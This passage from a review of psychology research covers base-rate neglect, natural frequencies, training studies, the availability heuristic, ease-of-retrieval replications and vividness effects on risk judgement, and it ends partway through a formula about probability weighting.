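Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that counts help partly because they require fewer steps of arithmetic. They also assume that human minds evolved to work with counts, because for most of history people learned about risks by meeting cases one at a time. Percentages became common only in the nineteenth century. In their view, errors with percentages don't show that people can't reason about base rates, just as a machine built to multiply Arabic numerals might still multiply correctly even though it produces garbage when given Roman ones. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby went further and proposed that some of our reasoning mechanisms take frequencies as input and give frequencies as output.

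Barbey and Sloman, in *Base-rate respect*, argue instead that counts help because they make *nested sets* easy to see. Counts make it clear that the women with cancer and a positive mammogram are a subset of all the women with a positive mammogram, while percentages obscure this. People can then work out the answer by thinking about which group sits inside which. On this account, anything else that made the sets visible should help as well.

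It is hard to tell whether Gigerenzer and Hoffrage or Barbey and Sloman are right, because natural frequencies are counts, show how the groups fit together and shorten the arithmetic all at once. Counts with a separate denominator for each group have only the first of these properties, but comparing them with natural frequencies doesn't settle the question, because both sides would expect such counts to help little.

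A better test is to keep the problem in probabilities and help people see its structure. In *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, people reasoned better when they could handle a pack of cards carrying the problem's information, whether it was given as single-event probabilities or as natural frequencies. This is evidence against the strong view that only natural frequencies improve reasoning. But a further experiment in the series found that the benefit did not come simply from making all the sets and subsets explicit in the pack, which is also hard to explain on the nested-sets account.

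In *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer examined whether differences in how people think predict who solves the problems. These differences should matter little if minds process counts automatically, and more if people have to analyse the sets. They did predict performance, which favours nested sets, as does the finding about the 342 students, but only mildly. Even if everybody took in counts without effort, they would still have to understand a wordy question and divide 8 by 103, and people who are good with numbers would do that better.

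A comparison that holds both the sets and the arithmetic constant would settle the matter, or come close. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage wrote a suitable version of the mammogram problem, in which 10.3% of women have a positive mammogram and 0.8% have both cancer and a positive mammogram. The answer takes one division, as it does when the problem states that 103 women in 1,000 have a positive mammogram and 8 of them also have cancer. If people are especially suited to reasoning with counts, they should still do better on the count version. If the advantage comes entirely from visible sets and short arithmetic, the two versions should be about equally easy, apart from the nuisance of decimals.

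In their reply to commentators, Barbey and Sloman noted general agreement that making the relations between sets clear reduces neglect, but much less agreement that this involves two systems of reasoning. That disagreement matters less to someone who only wants to write a clearer leaflet. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, want researchers to move on from it. They regard counts and diagrams as scaffolding for beginners, and propose studying how mathematically trained people manage with ordinary percentages. This is more a research programme than a finding, but it takes account of people's ability to learn, which the older theories mostly left aside.

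### Training

Many people convert counts into percentages, so an obvious remedy is to teach them the reverse. Gigerenzer reports that 160 gynaecologists tried to work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. Before the training, 21% got it right from the percentages. After a session on translating the percentages into natural frequencies, 87% did.

This is the largest improvement in this literature, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison, and Gigerenzer reports no later test of the same doctors. His evidence that such lessons last comes from a different study, which he ran with Peter Sedlmeier. They taught people in under two hours, and three months later those who had learned to use natural frequencies showed no sign of the forgetting that usually follows lessons in Bayes' rule.

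A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of trying such problems again, which can be large. Pighin, Ghin and Tentori (2026), in *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference*, gave 256 adults in Britain four problems about screening for an invented disease, all in natural frequencies. A day later the participants practised on six new problems. One group saw plain text. Another saw the key numbers highlighted and learned after each answer whether it was right. A third received the same feedback and watched a 32-second animation that sorted small figures by illness and test result. Everyone then tried the original four problems again, and once more 8 to 10 days later.

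Half of each group judged how likely a person with a positive result was to be ill, and the other half judged how likely a person with a negative result was to be healthy. With the two kinds of question weighted equally, average accuracy rose from 39% to 67% with plain text, from 35% to 65% with highlighting, and from 44% to 62% with the animation. All three groups scored about 60% on the final test and did about as well on the kind of question they had not practised. Neither highlighting nor the animation was reliably better than practice alone.

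These results don't contradict the gynaecologists' 87%, because Pighin and colleagues taught nobody a method. The results do suggest that some of the gain in any training study comes from practice. It is unclear how much people learned, because the test problems used the same numbers each time and participants may have remembered how the problems worked. Participants also showed little base-rate neglect before practice, when only 15% of their wrong answers about positive results gave the test's detection rate and nearly half matched none of the errors that psychologists have catalogued.

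Counts have another limitation when the base rate changes. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, compared natural frequencies with odds in a randomised crossover trial. Each of the 329 medical and psychology students worked with both formats in random order, without training. The trial used the numbers from the mammogram problem but described a viral infection. In the odds version, the odds that a person is infected are 10 to 990, and a positive test multiplies the odds by eight, to 80 to 990.

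For one positive test, 36.2% of students found the correct answer with counts and 21.6% with odds. The most common mistake with counts was to give the detection rate, 8 out of 10, which is the inverse fallacy. Schulz and colleagues then asked about a person who tests positive twice. With odds, this takes one more multiplication by eight, which gives 640 to 990, or about 39%, assuming the two tests' errors are independent. With counts, the student must turn 8 out of 10 and 95 out of 990 back into rates and apply them to the 8 infected and 95 healthy people who tested positive the first time. About 15 people then test positive twice, of whom about 6 are infected. For this question, 4.9% found the correct answer with counts and 10.6% with odds.

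Of the students who had solved the single-test problem with counts, 10% could extend their solution to a second test, compared with 41% of those who had used odds. Both figures are low, but the reversal in favour of odds makes sense. After one positive test, the answer becomes the base rate for the next test, and a count of one population has its original base rate built in. Students nevertheless found odds much harder to understand.

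### Two hundred rounds of feedback

People might not need frequency formats or training if they could see what happens. A doctor who follows up enough patients with positive tests can learn how many were ill without calculating anything. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) gave 128 students in California an ideal opportunity to learn this way, using the numbers from the cab problem. In each of 200 rounds, a computer picked a project at random from 15 successes and 85 failures, then ran a test that was right 80% of the time. The students estimated how likely the project was to be a success if the test was positive, and if it was negative. They then saw the test result and whether the project was a success. All earlier results stayed on the screen, and accurate estimates raised the students' chance of winning $25.

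Half the students knew from the start that the base rate was 15% and the test was 80% accurate. In the first round, 56% of them ignored the base rate completely, answering 80% for a positive test and 20% for a negative one. The group's average answer for a positive test fell from 64% in the first round to 54% after 200 rounds, still above the correct answer of 41%. About 13% of the students gave these same answers, 80% and 20%, in both the first round and the last.

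The other half knew only that some projects were successes and that the test could be wrong. They had no figures to calculate from, so they had to rely on what they saw, and their average estimate ended at 46%. They finished closer to the truth than the informed students because some of the informed students had begun by ignoring the base rate. The rest of the informed group did about as well as the uninformed one.

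Esponda and colleagues blame a wrong *mental model*, an understanding of the problem that leaves out something important but makes a person confident in the answer. "The test is right 80% of the time, so a positive result is right 80% of the time" sounds like a complete solution, and someone who believes it has no reason to check. No single outcome contradicts it, because that person already expects one positive test in five to be wrong. The mistake shows only if someone keeps a tally. If the true figure were 80%, the chance that four or fewer of ten positive tests would be right is less than 1%, but it takes about 34 rounds to see ten positive tests.

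Several variations on the experiment, all with the same 200 rounds, support this explanation:

| What students received | Average answer for a positive test, round 200 |
|---|---|
| Base rate and accuracy | 54% |
| Neither figure | 46% |
| Both figures, and a message that their first answers were wrong | 43% |
| Both figures, with results summarised | 44% |
| Neither figure, with results summarised | 41% |

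The message did not explain the mistake, but it was enough to make students reconsider, and those who had ignored the base rate then learned about as well as everyone else. This kind of feedback had no obvious effect on Pighin and colleagues' participants, but they had no series of outcomes from which to work out a better answer.

In another variation, students could lock in their answers at any point, though this didn't let them go home earlier. Only half of those who knew the figures chose to see more than 20 rounds, compared with 94% of those who did not. By round 20, a student has typically seen about six positive tests. Someone who knows how to use the figures needs less evidence, so stopping early is not always a sign of misplaced confidence.

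Students did not have to count past results themselves, because the summaries included a small table showing how often each combination of test result and outcome had occurred and what share of positive tests had turned out to be successes. In effect, Esponda and colleagues gave students natural frequencies from the students' own experience. Even then, 8% of those who knew the base rate and the test's accuracy ignored the base rate completely in both the first round and the last.

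To compare the effects of confidence and inattention, Esponda and colleagues fitted a simple learning model:

current answer = (η × first answer + σn × observed rate) / (η + σn)

Here η is the weight a person gives their first answer, measured in observations; n is the number of relevant outcomes so far; and σ is the share of those outcomes that the person in effect uses. For positive tests, η was 4.2 among students who knew the figures and 2.2 among those who didn't. The corresponding values of σ were 0.10 and 0.18. A typical student saw 59 positive tests in 200 rounds, so informed students learned as if they had seen about 6 of them, and uninformed students as if they had seen about 11.

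Putting 64% and 41% into the equation gives a final answer of about 51% for the informed students. If they had been as attentive as the other students but kept their own level of confidence, it would have been about 48%. Esponda and colleagues conclude that confidence and inattention matter about equally. This conclusion depends on their assumption that people who saw the summaries used all the information in them.

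Esponda and colleagues also tested a problem that didn't involve base rates. A participant and a computer vote between a safe $6 and a gamble that pays $10 or nothing, and the gamble goes ahead only if both vote for it. The computer votes for the gamble only when it will pay $10, so a person who votes for it gets either $10 or the safe $6. Most people miss this and think they are choosing how much risk to take. After 99 rounds, 57% of those who knew the payoffs and the computer's rule voted correctly, compared with 75% of those who knew neither. When the researchers made the description needlessly complicated, people were less sure of their first answers, and 70% of those with full information voted correctly by the end. This fits the idea that confidence was the obstacle to learning.

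Nearly all the students in the original experiment gave the right answers once they had seen enough summarised evidence. Esponda and colleagues then gave both groups a new problem, telling them that the base rate was 95% and the test was right 85% of the time. Complete neglect was less common among students who had known the figures in the original problem (25%) than among those who had not (47%), so some had learned that the base rate matters and not just that the answer to the original problem was 41%. But they had not learned how much it matters, since their average answer for a negative test was 41% when it should have been 77%.

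## How do researchers test whether people judge frequency by what comes to mind?

Esponda and colleagues' students could see every past result on the screen, but people judging how often something happens usually have to rely on memory. According to the availability heuristic, they judge it common if instances come to mind easily. To test this, an experiment must show that people misjudge frequencies, what came to their minds, and whether it led them to the wrong answer.

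### Letters, paths and famous names

Tversky and Kahneman ran ten studies with about 1,500 participants. In the best known, they asked whether letters such as K appear more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. A typical text has about twice as many words with K in third place as in first. They expected people to say first, because they thought words like "kitchen" were easier to think of than words like "bake".

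In Tversky and Kahneman's study, 152 participants judged whether K, L, N, R and V appear more often as the first or third letter of a word. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, while 47 chose third for most. The median estimate for every letter was that it came first twice as often as third. In other versions of the task, paying people for accuracy made no difference. Many Labs 3, a large replication project, repeated the task in 2016 with about 2,900 participants, whose average answer favoured first place by half a standard deviation.

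So the mistake is real, but participants in the original study didn't have to list any words, and the choice of letters allows another explanation. In the word count that Tversky and Kahneman used, only eight consonants are more common as the third letter of a word than as the first, and they tested five of those. Someone who believed that consonants tend to begin words would be right about most consonants and wrong about all five, without trying to recall any words.

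In other tasks, people can see the instances on the page. One task showed two blocks of X's, with three rows of eight in block A and nine rows of two in block B, and asked about the number of paths in each. A path runs from top to bottom through one X in each row. Of 54 people, 46 thought A had more paths, and the median estimates were 40 for A and 18 for B. Both have 512, because 8³ = 2⁹. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that A's paths are shorter and easier to tell apart, and that eight of them (the columns) are visible at once.

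In a similar task, the block had six rows, each with five X's and one O. Most people (54 of 73) thought more paths had six X's than had five X's and one O, but the true shares are 33% and 40%. When Tversky and Kahneman described the same problem as six players each drawing a card from a deck that was five-sixths X's, 71 of 82 people correctly chose five X's and one O. People apparently answered differently when they could see individual paths, although nobody recorded which paths they noticed.

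The famous-names study measured both recall and judgements of frequency. Participants heard a recorded list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. One group then wrote down all the names they could remember, and another judged whether the list had more men or more women. The first group recalled an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others. In the second group, 80 of the 99 participants wrongly said that the sex with the famous names was more numerous.

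Recall is easier to study with a list than with letters, because the experimenter knows what people heard. Words containing a given letter are scattered through each person's vocabulary. Tversky and Kahneman could still have given people two minutes to list words with K in each position, as they did with similar tasks in their first two studies. In those studies, people had seven seconds to guess how many words they could make from nine letters, or how many members of a category they could name. Across problems, average guesses correlated with the average numbers people produced at 0.96 in the first study and 0.93 in the second. So people can tell quickly how productive a search of memory will be, but neither study had them judge how common anything was in the world.

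### How many come to mind, or how easily?

The famous-names result fits two versions of the heuristic. A person might remember twelve women and eight men and conclude that there were more women. Or the women's names might come to mind more easily, and the person might take that ease as a sign that there were many of them.

Counting alone could explain the result. Of the 86 people who wrote down names, 57 remembered more famous names than less famous ones, 13 remembered fewer, and 16 remembered equal numbers. If they had all judged by counting the names they remembered, and half of those with a tie had guessed wrong, 65 of the 86 (76%) would have chosen the wrong sex. In the group that made the judgement, 81% did. The comparison is rough because the groups were made up of different people, but it suggests that counting would account for most of the errors, leaving few to be explained by how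 easy the names felt to recall.

Tversky and Kahneman's definition refers to how easily instances come to mind, which they thought people could assess without retrieving any. But they also suggested that people might count the instances they retrieve in a short time, and that number is hard to distinguish from ease. The psychologist Shelley Taylor objected in 1982 that if people judge by the content of what they recall, the heuristic is rather trivial, because "one's judgments are always based on what comes to mind".

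The idea that people judge frequency by what comes to mind makes definite predictions if it means that they count the cases they recall. In *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser defined this count as the number of deaths from each cause that a person can recall among family, friends and acquaintances. They measured ease of recall by how often the hazard's name appears in print, assuming that people process familiar words more fluently. When people judged which of two hazards was more common, the number of cases recalled predicted their answers better than print frequency did.

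### Six examples or twelve

Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, tested whether people judge by how much they recall or by how easily they recall it. They asked 40 female students in Germany to describe either 6 or 12 occasions when they had behaved either assertively or unassertively. Pretests had shown that most people could easily think of 8 or 9 examples but found it very hard to think of more than 10. Recalling 12 examples of assertiveness rather than 6 should therefore make people feel more assertive if they judge by amount, but less assertive if they judge by ease.

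The students then rated themselves on a ten-point scale, with higher numbers meaning more assertive:

| Examples described | Assertive behaviour | Unassertive behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| 12 | 5.2 | 6.2 |

Students who described twelve assertive acts rated themselves as less assertive than those who described six, and about as assertive as those who described six unassertive acts. With ten people or fewer in each group, the pattern fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). A second experiment with 158 students found the same pattern at a statistically significant level, although the differences were only about half a point on a nine-point scale.

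People asked for twelve examples might run out of good ones, and the weak ones at the end might lower their self-ratings. To check this, Schwarz and colleagues had two judges rate the last two examples from a small sample of participants in the second experiment. The final examples on the longer lists were at least as extreme as those on the shorter lists.

In a third experiment, 78 students listened to meditation music as they wrote. Schwarz and colleagues told some of them that the music helped people remember acting assertively, and others that it helped people remember acting unassertively. Students who were told it helped with assertive memories could attribute the ease of recalling six assertive acts to the music. When the music could not explain how the task felt, students rated themselves as more assertive after six assertive examples (5.6) than after twelve (4.5). When it could,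 the order reversed (3.9 after six and 4.8 after twelve). Students seemed to use the feeling of ease only when they thought it reflected something about themselves.

In the music experiment, students rated twelve examples only slightly harder to recall than six (6.7 against 5.9 on a nine-point scale), a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the experiment with the best evidence that people interpret a feeling of difficulty did not clearly produce that feeling. The self-ratings also combined several questions, such as how much the students wanted to become more assertive, and none asked how often anything happened.

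### What happened in later studies

By 2014 many researchers had compared short lists with long ones, on subjects from public transport to health risks. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 263 published and unpublished studies. Where experimenters expected the usual effect and asked for a judgement directly about what people had recalled, the average correlation between list length and judgement was 0.25, equivalent to a difference of about half a standard deviation between the short-list and long-list groups.

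Unpublished studies found smaller effects, which suggests publication bias. If journals mostly accept significant results, small studies get published only when they happen to find large effects. One common correction plots each study's effect against its standard error, a measure of imprecision, and extends the trend to a standard error of zero. This gave a correlation of 0.10. A variant that uses the squared standard error gave 0.19, and a method that fills in apparently missing studies gave 0.16. Weingarten and Hutchinson preferred 0.19, following the usual rule that the variant is more accurate when the simpler method finds an effect.

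The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack disputes this figure in a 2021 Replication Index post, *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* He found that seven data points from tiny samples strongly influenced the trend. Six came from one unpublished dissertation, whose 198 children were divided by age and topic into groups of seven to nine. When he weighted the data by sample size, the simpler correction gave an effect of 0.01. A fresh analysis of published studies, including some from after 2014, also gave an effect of about zero.

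Schimmack acknowledges that larger studies can find smaller effects for reasons other than publication bias, so the Replication Index analysis included a second check. Of 128 published tests, 83% were significant, but most of those were only just significant. From the spread of the results, Schimmack estimated that only 8% of all the tests researchers had run, including any they never published, would have been significant. Some of the published effects may still be real. For example, one set of experiments provided fairly strong evidence that people who had to recall many facts about an event, such as New Year's Eve, rated their memory of it as worse than did people who had to recall only a few.

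Two large attempts to repeat the assertiveness experiment avoid most of these statistical arguments, and neither found a significant effect. David Yeager and colleagues tested a nationally representative sample of 1,325 people, and Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer tested 661 people. Schimmack describes the study by Groncki and colleagues as the first preregistered replication, meaning that the researchers had fixed their plans in advance. Based on the published test statistics, the correlations were about 0.03 and 0.05 in size, compared with about 0.2 in Schwarz and colleagues' second experiment. If the true correlation were 0.10, the lowest of Weingarten and Hutchinson's corrected estimates, the chance of both studies finding no significant effect would be only about 1%.

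Groncki and colleagues also ran three experiments on eyewitnesses, with more than 300 people in each. They varied how many reasons people gave for identifying someone, or how many examples of a good or bad memory they listed. Counting the replication, the longer task felt harder in three of the four experiments, as intended. But neither the witnesses' confidence nor the assertiveness ratings changed.

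Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm (2025), in *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, found much the same in two preregistered experiments with 392 people in total. In one, people saw brand logos paired with pleasant and unpleasant words, then tried to recall either one or four of the words before rating each brand. Recalling one word felt easier than recalling four, but made no detectable difference to the brand ratings. However, even people asked to recall one word found it hard, rating its ease at 2.7 on average on a scale where 7 meant "very easy". The experiment therefore provides little evidence about recall that feels effortless.

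Ingendahl and colleagues did find that pairings with pleasant or unpleasant words had more influence on people who said recall was easy. This could mean that the feeling of ease matters when it arises naturally, but better memory for the words could also explain both the ease and the greater influence. A similar problem affects Weingarten and Hutchinson's finding that reported ease accounted for about half of the average effect. Researchers had not assigned people to feel more or less ease on lists of the same length, so those who reported more ease may have differed in other ways.

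The assertiveness experiment therefore no longer supports much. Its failure counts against the claim that making recall feel difficult reliably changes people's judgements, but not against the simpler idea that people judge frequency by how many cases they remember, because that idea never predicted the result.

### When people discount ease

The effect may also be hard to find because people can often tell why recall is difficult. Raghubir and Menon (2005), in *When and why is ease of retrieval informative?*, argue that people pay attention to ease when it differs from what they expected, unless the task explains the difference. Someone who struggles to list twelve good things about a restaurant may realise that twelve is a lot to ask for, in which case the difficulty isn't evidence about the restaurant. Participants in the assertiveness experiments could have reasoned the same way, since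 the experimenter had chosen the number.

In 2004 Daniel Oppenheimer reported evidence that people discount instances that are easy to recall for an obvious but irrelevant reason. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that someone who has just seen *Jaws* might overestimate the chance of a shark attack because an attack is easy to imagine. But that person knows why sharks are on their mind and may allow for it. If Oppenheimer is right, availability should mislead people most when they don't know why something comes to mind, for instance when they have forgotten the film.

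Weingarten and Hutchinson found some support for this in experiments that, like the one with music, gave people another explanation for how easy or hard recall felt. The effect tended to be weaker or reversed in these experiments, though publication bias may also have affected the results. But most people who heard the famous-names lists got the answer wrong, even though fame is an obvious reason to remember Elizabeth Taylor. They may have failed to discount the ease of remembering famous names, or they may have judged from the names they could recall and ignored how easy recall felt.

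### Do people need to recall anything?

People might also know roughly how common things are without recalling examples. In the late 1970s the psychologists Lynn Hasher and Rose Zacks proposed that people automatically register how often they encounter things, and later work suggested that this happens whenever they pay attention. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that people might sometimes rely on such a "frequency counter". Because memory is unreliable, the resulting estimates should drift towards the average, so rare things seem more common than they are and common things seem rarer. Hertwig and colleagues call this the regressed-frequency mechanism. In their tests with hazards, it predicted people's judgements almost exactly as well as the number of remembered cases did.

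In 1998 Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer tested precise versions of the availability heuristic on the letter task and found that none predicted people's judgements well. Tversky and Kahneman had never measured which words came to mind, so this result challenges the heuristic on one of its most famous examples. Drift towards the average does not necessarily explain the original error either. If people's estimates for K had merely drifted towards an even split, they would still have said that K was more common in third place. Their answer could reverse only if the estimates drifted towards something else, such as the pattern for consonants in general, most of which are more common in first place.

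Letter positions may also be an unusually poor test of availability. Few people have had a reason to notice the third letter of a word, but many can recall a neighbour who had a heart attack. Even if a study finds no availability effect with letters, people may still rely on such memories when they judge how common a disease is.

### What a study has to measure

To test whether availability explains the mistake about K, an experimenter should ask people for their judgement and also have them list words with K in each position, recording how many they produce in a fixed time, how soon the first one comes and how easy the search feels. The same people should also judge letters that really are more common in first place, to rule out a general belief about consonants. Availability would be a good explanation if people's judgements followed their own recall from letter to letter, including where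 recall and true frequency disagree.

Common things are usually easier to remember, so a match between recall and judged frequency doesn't show that people judge by what they recall. Someone could judge letter positions from a perfect mental tally, without searching for any words, and still recall more words for the positions they judged more common. The famous-names lists avoid this problem by making the less numerous sex easier to recall. To complete the test, each participant would have to both judge the frequencies and recall the names. Some would judge first and others would recall first, because writing out the names could change the judgement.

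Experimenters also have to vary either the number of examples people recall or the ease of recalling them, while holding the other constant, to tell which one affects judgement. Asking for twelve examples instead of six changes both. Schwarz and colleagues' music experiment came closer, because students who wrote the same number of examples had different reasons to trust or discount how easy or hard recall felt, but it has the weaknesses described above.

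The same requirements apply to studies of real hazards. Hertwig and colleagues note that researchers who used availability to explain people's estimates of death rates usually did so after seeing the results, without testing a prediction. If a survey records only those estimates, researchers cannot tell whether any particular deaths came to mind.

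## Do vivid details make a risk seem larger?

Vivid details sometimes make a danger seem more common or more likely, but a colourful phrase or a photograph is often not enough. Many of the best-known experiments measured something other than judged risk, such as people's opinions, plans or the amount they would pay.

### What experimenters change and what they measure

Suppose a fire brigade wants people to take kitchen fires more seriously. Its leaflet could give the number of fires in the town last year, or tell the story of one family whose kitchen burned down. It could add a photograph, replace "property damage" with "melted cupboards", or name a cause, such as an unattended chip pan. Psychologists make the same kinds of changes to the messages they test. In their meta-analysis of vividness and persuasion, Blondé and Girandola counted twelve ways of making a message vivid.

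Some of these changes also alter the information readers get. A photograph can leave the facts as they were, but the story replaces a count with a single case, and the detail about the chip pan shows how a fire might start. Someone who worries more after reading about the chip pan may be responding to that new information rather than to its vividness.

Researchers also measure different outcomes, such as how long people look at the leaflet, how much of it they remember, how common they think fires are, how worried they feel, or what they would pay for a fire blanket. An effect on one of these need not carry over to the others. Smith and Shaffer's readers noticed that a text was more colourful but remembered no more of it. In 1988 Collins and three colleagues found that people rated a vivid message as more persuasive than a dull one, although it did no more to change their own opinions.

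### One case against many

In 1975 Richard Nisbett and Eugene Borgida told students about an experiment in which people heard a stranger apparently having a seizure. Most of those people had helped late or not at all. Students who were told this result made much the same predictions about particular participants as students who were not. But when the researchers instead told students that two participants had failed to help, the students readily concluded that most of the others had failed too.

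So people changed their beliefs about the group after learning about two cases, but facts about the group hardly affected how they judged a case. The two participants seemed ordinary, which makes vividness an unlikely explanation. People can apparently give a case more weight than a statistic simply because it is about an individual.

Two years later, Borgida and Nisbett gave students who were choosing psychology courses either average ratings from many earlier students or live comments from a few. The comments influenced their choices more. A later paper on vividness in decisions, *beyond the obvious*, cites this experiment as evidence that people give vivid information disproportionate weight. But students who speak in person can also give reasons, which an average rating doesn't include.

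In 1980, Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Nisbett used a more striking case, a detailed magazine-style account of a woman who had lived on welfare for many years. They told some readers that a stay of this length was typical, and others that most people left welfare much sooner. Both groups then thought worse of welfare recipients in general than people who had not read the account, and being told that she was unusual made little difference. A second experiment, which used a filmed interview with a humane or a brutal prison guard, gave similar results for opinions of prison guards.

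The study by Hamill and colleagues is good evidence that people generalise from cases they have reason to think are unusual. It is weaker evidence about vividness, because no participants read a dull account of the same woman for comparison. The study also asked what welfare recipients and guards were like, not how many people stay on welfare for years.

### The search for a general effect

In 1982 Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed laboratory studies of whether vivid information influences judgement more than less vivid information. They concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all". Concrete wording and pictures mostly made no difference. Case stories influenced judgement more than statistics did, but Taylor and Thompson doubted that vividness was the reason, since people may make poor use of statistics.

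They also thought the usual experiment was unlikely to reveal an effect. One group reads a vivid message and another reads a plain one, and both pay attention because they have nothing else to look at. Effects are easier to find when several things compete for attention. In a 1975 experiment by Taylor and Susan Fiske, people watched a conversation from different seats and thought the speaker they were facing had more influence over it. Contrast with the surroundings also draws attention in Bordalo and colleagues' model of how people use statistics. A plane crash on the evening news competes with other stories, so experiments that show people a single message may underestimate its effect.

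Vivid details can also make a message less persuasive. In a 1993 experiment by Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly, people who heard a vivid version of an editorial agreed with it less than people who heard a plain one. Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, proposed an explanation called the availability-valence hypothesis. It holds that a vivid message makes people think more about the subject, which brings more information to mind, and that their attitude depends on whether this information is favourable. An earlier paper, *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, reports experiments that support the hypothesis. A vivid leaflet about flying might therefore remind one reader of a crash and another of how rarely planes crash. But the hypothesis can fit almost any result unless researchers find out beforehand what people are likely to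 think of.

Blondé and Girandola found more support for an effect of vividness than Taylor and Thompson did. In 43 experiments with 7,575 participants, vivid messages shifted attitudes by an average of 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39, in the direction the message argued for. A shift of 0.31 means that a randomly chosen reader of a vivid message will have a more favourable attitude than a randomly chosen reader of a plain one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect.

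Even these modest averages may be too high. When Blondé and Girandola left out the most extreme results, each average fell by nearly half, to 0.17 and 0.22. They considered their findings unchanged because both effects were still statistically significant. They also thought publication bias unlikely because their test for it was not significant. The test is weak evidence against publication bias, since the p-values were 0.07 and 0.09 and their plots were lopsided in the way that publication bias would produce.

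Vividness also had a larger effect on attitudes when the topic was pleasant, such as a product for sale, than when it was unpleasant, such as HIV testing. The difference was 0.41 standard deviations, which is larger than the average effect. There was no clear difference for intentions, but the result for attitudes suggests that vivid warnings may work less well than vivid advertisements.

Effects were larger in experiments whose participants remembered more of the message, which seems to support the availability heuristic. But only eight experiments had figures for attitudes and four for intentions, and how many facts people remember depends partly on how many the message contains. Blondé and Girandola included only experiments that measured attitudes or intentions, so their averages don't show whether a vivid leaflet would change anyone's estimate of how many kitchen fires occur.

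A later meta-analysis of experiments on single cases in the media did include estimates of frequency. The effects seemed largest for judgements about the world, such as how common something is or what the public thinks, rather than for readers' own attitudes. Research on persuasion might suggest the opposite, but it hardly measured frequency. However, the result became less secure once the researchers allowed for overlap between measurements, because five answers from one person are less informative than one answer from each of five people.

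Case stories could raise estimates of frequency without being vivid. *Effects of exemplification in news reports on the perception of social issues* describes an experiment in which people received different versions of a report on American family farms, a minority of which were in trouble. One version described only failing farms, while another described failing and successful farms in their true proportions. Readers who took the first set of farms as a fair sample would think failure was far more common than it was, even if the writing was dull. To isolate vividness, an experimenter would have to keep the same mix of farms and change only how vividly the report described them.

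### Feelings instead of examples

Vivid stories about danger are often upsetting, so they may raise risk estimates by changing people's mood. In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky tested this by asking participants to read a realistic newspaper report of one person's death and then estimate how many people die each year from various causes. If the report affected estimates by making similar deaths easier to recall, a story about a fatal fire should have raised estimates most for fires, somewhat less for other accidents, and hardly at all for leukaemia.

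Estimates rose about as much for unrelated causes of death as for similar ones. A sad story in which nobody died also raised them, and a happy story lowered them. Johnson and Tversky concluded that the stories had changed people's mood, which affected their judgements of risks in general.

Recall of instances does not easily explain this result, because a story about a fire gives no one an extra example of leukaemia. The result also exposes a gap in many studies of vividness. An experimenter who had asked only about fires would have found that the story raised estimates of deaths from fire, and might have credited availability. Asking about a few unrelated hazards would be a simple safeguard. Estimates may also rise across the whole list because upset people write down bigger numbers, without believing that any hazard has become more common relative to the others.

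How an emotion affects risk judgement probably depends on more than whether it is unpleasant. In 2001 Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner reported that frightened people judged risks more pessimistically, while angry people judged them more optimistically. A news story that makes readers angry at a careless airline may therefore affect them differently from one that makes them picture the crash.

People may also use their feelings about a hazard to judge how dangerous it is, a shortcut known as the *affect heuristic*. In 2000 Melissa Finucane and colleagues showed that people who learned that a technology was riskier also thought it less beneficial, even though they had learned nothing about its benefits. Likewise, people who learned that a technology was more beneficial thought it less risky. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reports two large replications in which judgements of risk and benefit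 again moved strongly in opposite directions across three technologies. Participants in these experiments judged how risky a technology was, but a person can call nuclear power very risky without expecting it to kill many people this year.

### Paying to avoid a frightening outcome

In *Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions* (1993), Johnson, Hershey, Meszaros and Kunreuther asked people about imaginary insurance policies. People were willing to pay more for flight insurance that covered only death from terrorism than for insurance that covered death from any cause.

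A policy that covers death from any cause includes everything in a policy that covers only terrorism, so it cannot be worth less. Suppose the chance of dying on a flight is 1 in 10 million from a terrorist attack and 3 in 10 million from any cause. Cover of $100,000 would then be worth 1 cent for terrorism alone and 3 cents for any cause.

Stott and Reimers (2008) give the usual explanation, that mentioning terrorism makes it easier to think of and therefore makes it seem more likely. That may be right, but what people will pay is not a measure of probability. A traveller might pay extra because terrorism is a frightening thought and buying a policy is soothing. Or the phrase "any cause" may not have brought terrorism to mind, in which case the traveller undervalued the broader policy instead of overvaluing the narrow one. To choose between these explanations, the researchers would have needed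 to ask how likely people thought each kind of death was. (How people actually insure themselves after disasters is a separate matter.)

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, proposed that people are less sensitive to probability when an outcome arouses strong feelings. They asked 40 people to choose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. When both prizes were certain, 35% chose the kiss, compared with 70% when each prize had a 1% chance.

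Ordinarily the change in probability should make no difference. Let v be how much someone values a prize and π(0.01) the weight they give to a 1% chance. They should choose the chance of a kiss if

π(0.01) × v(kiss) > π(0.01) × v($50)

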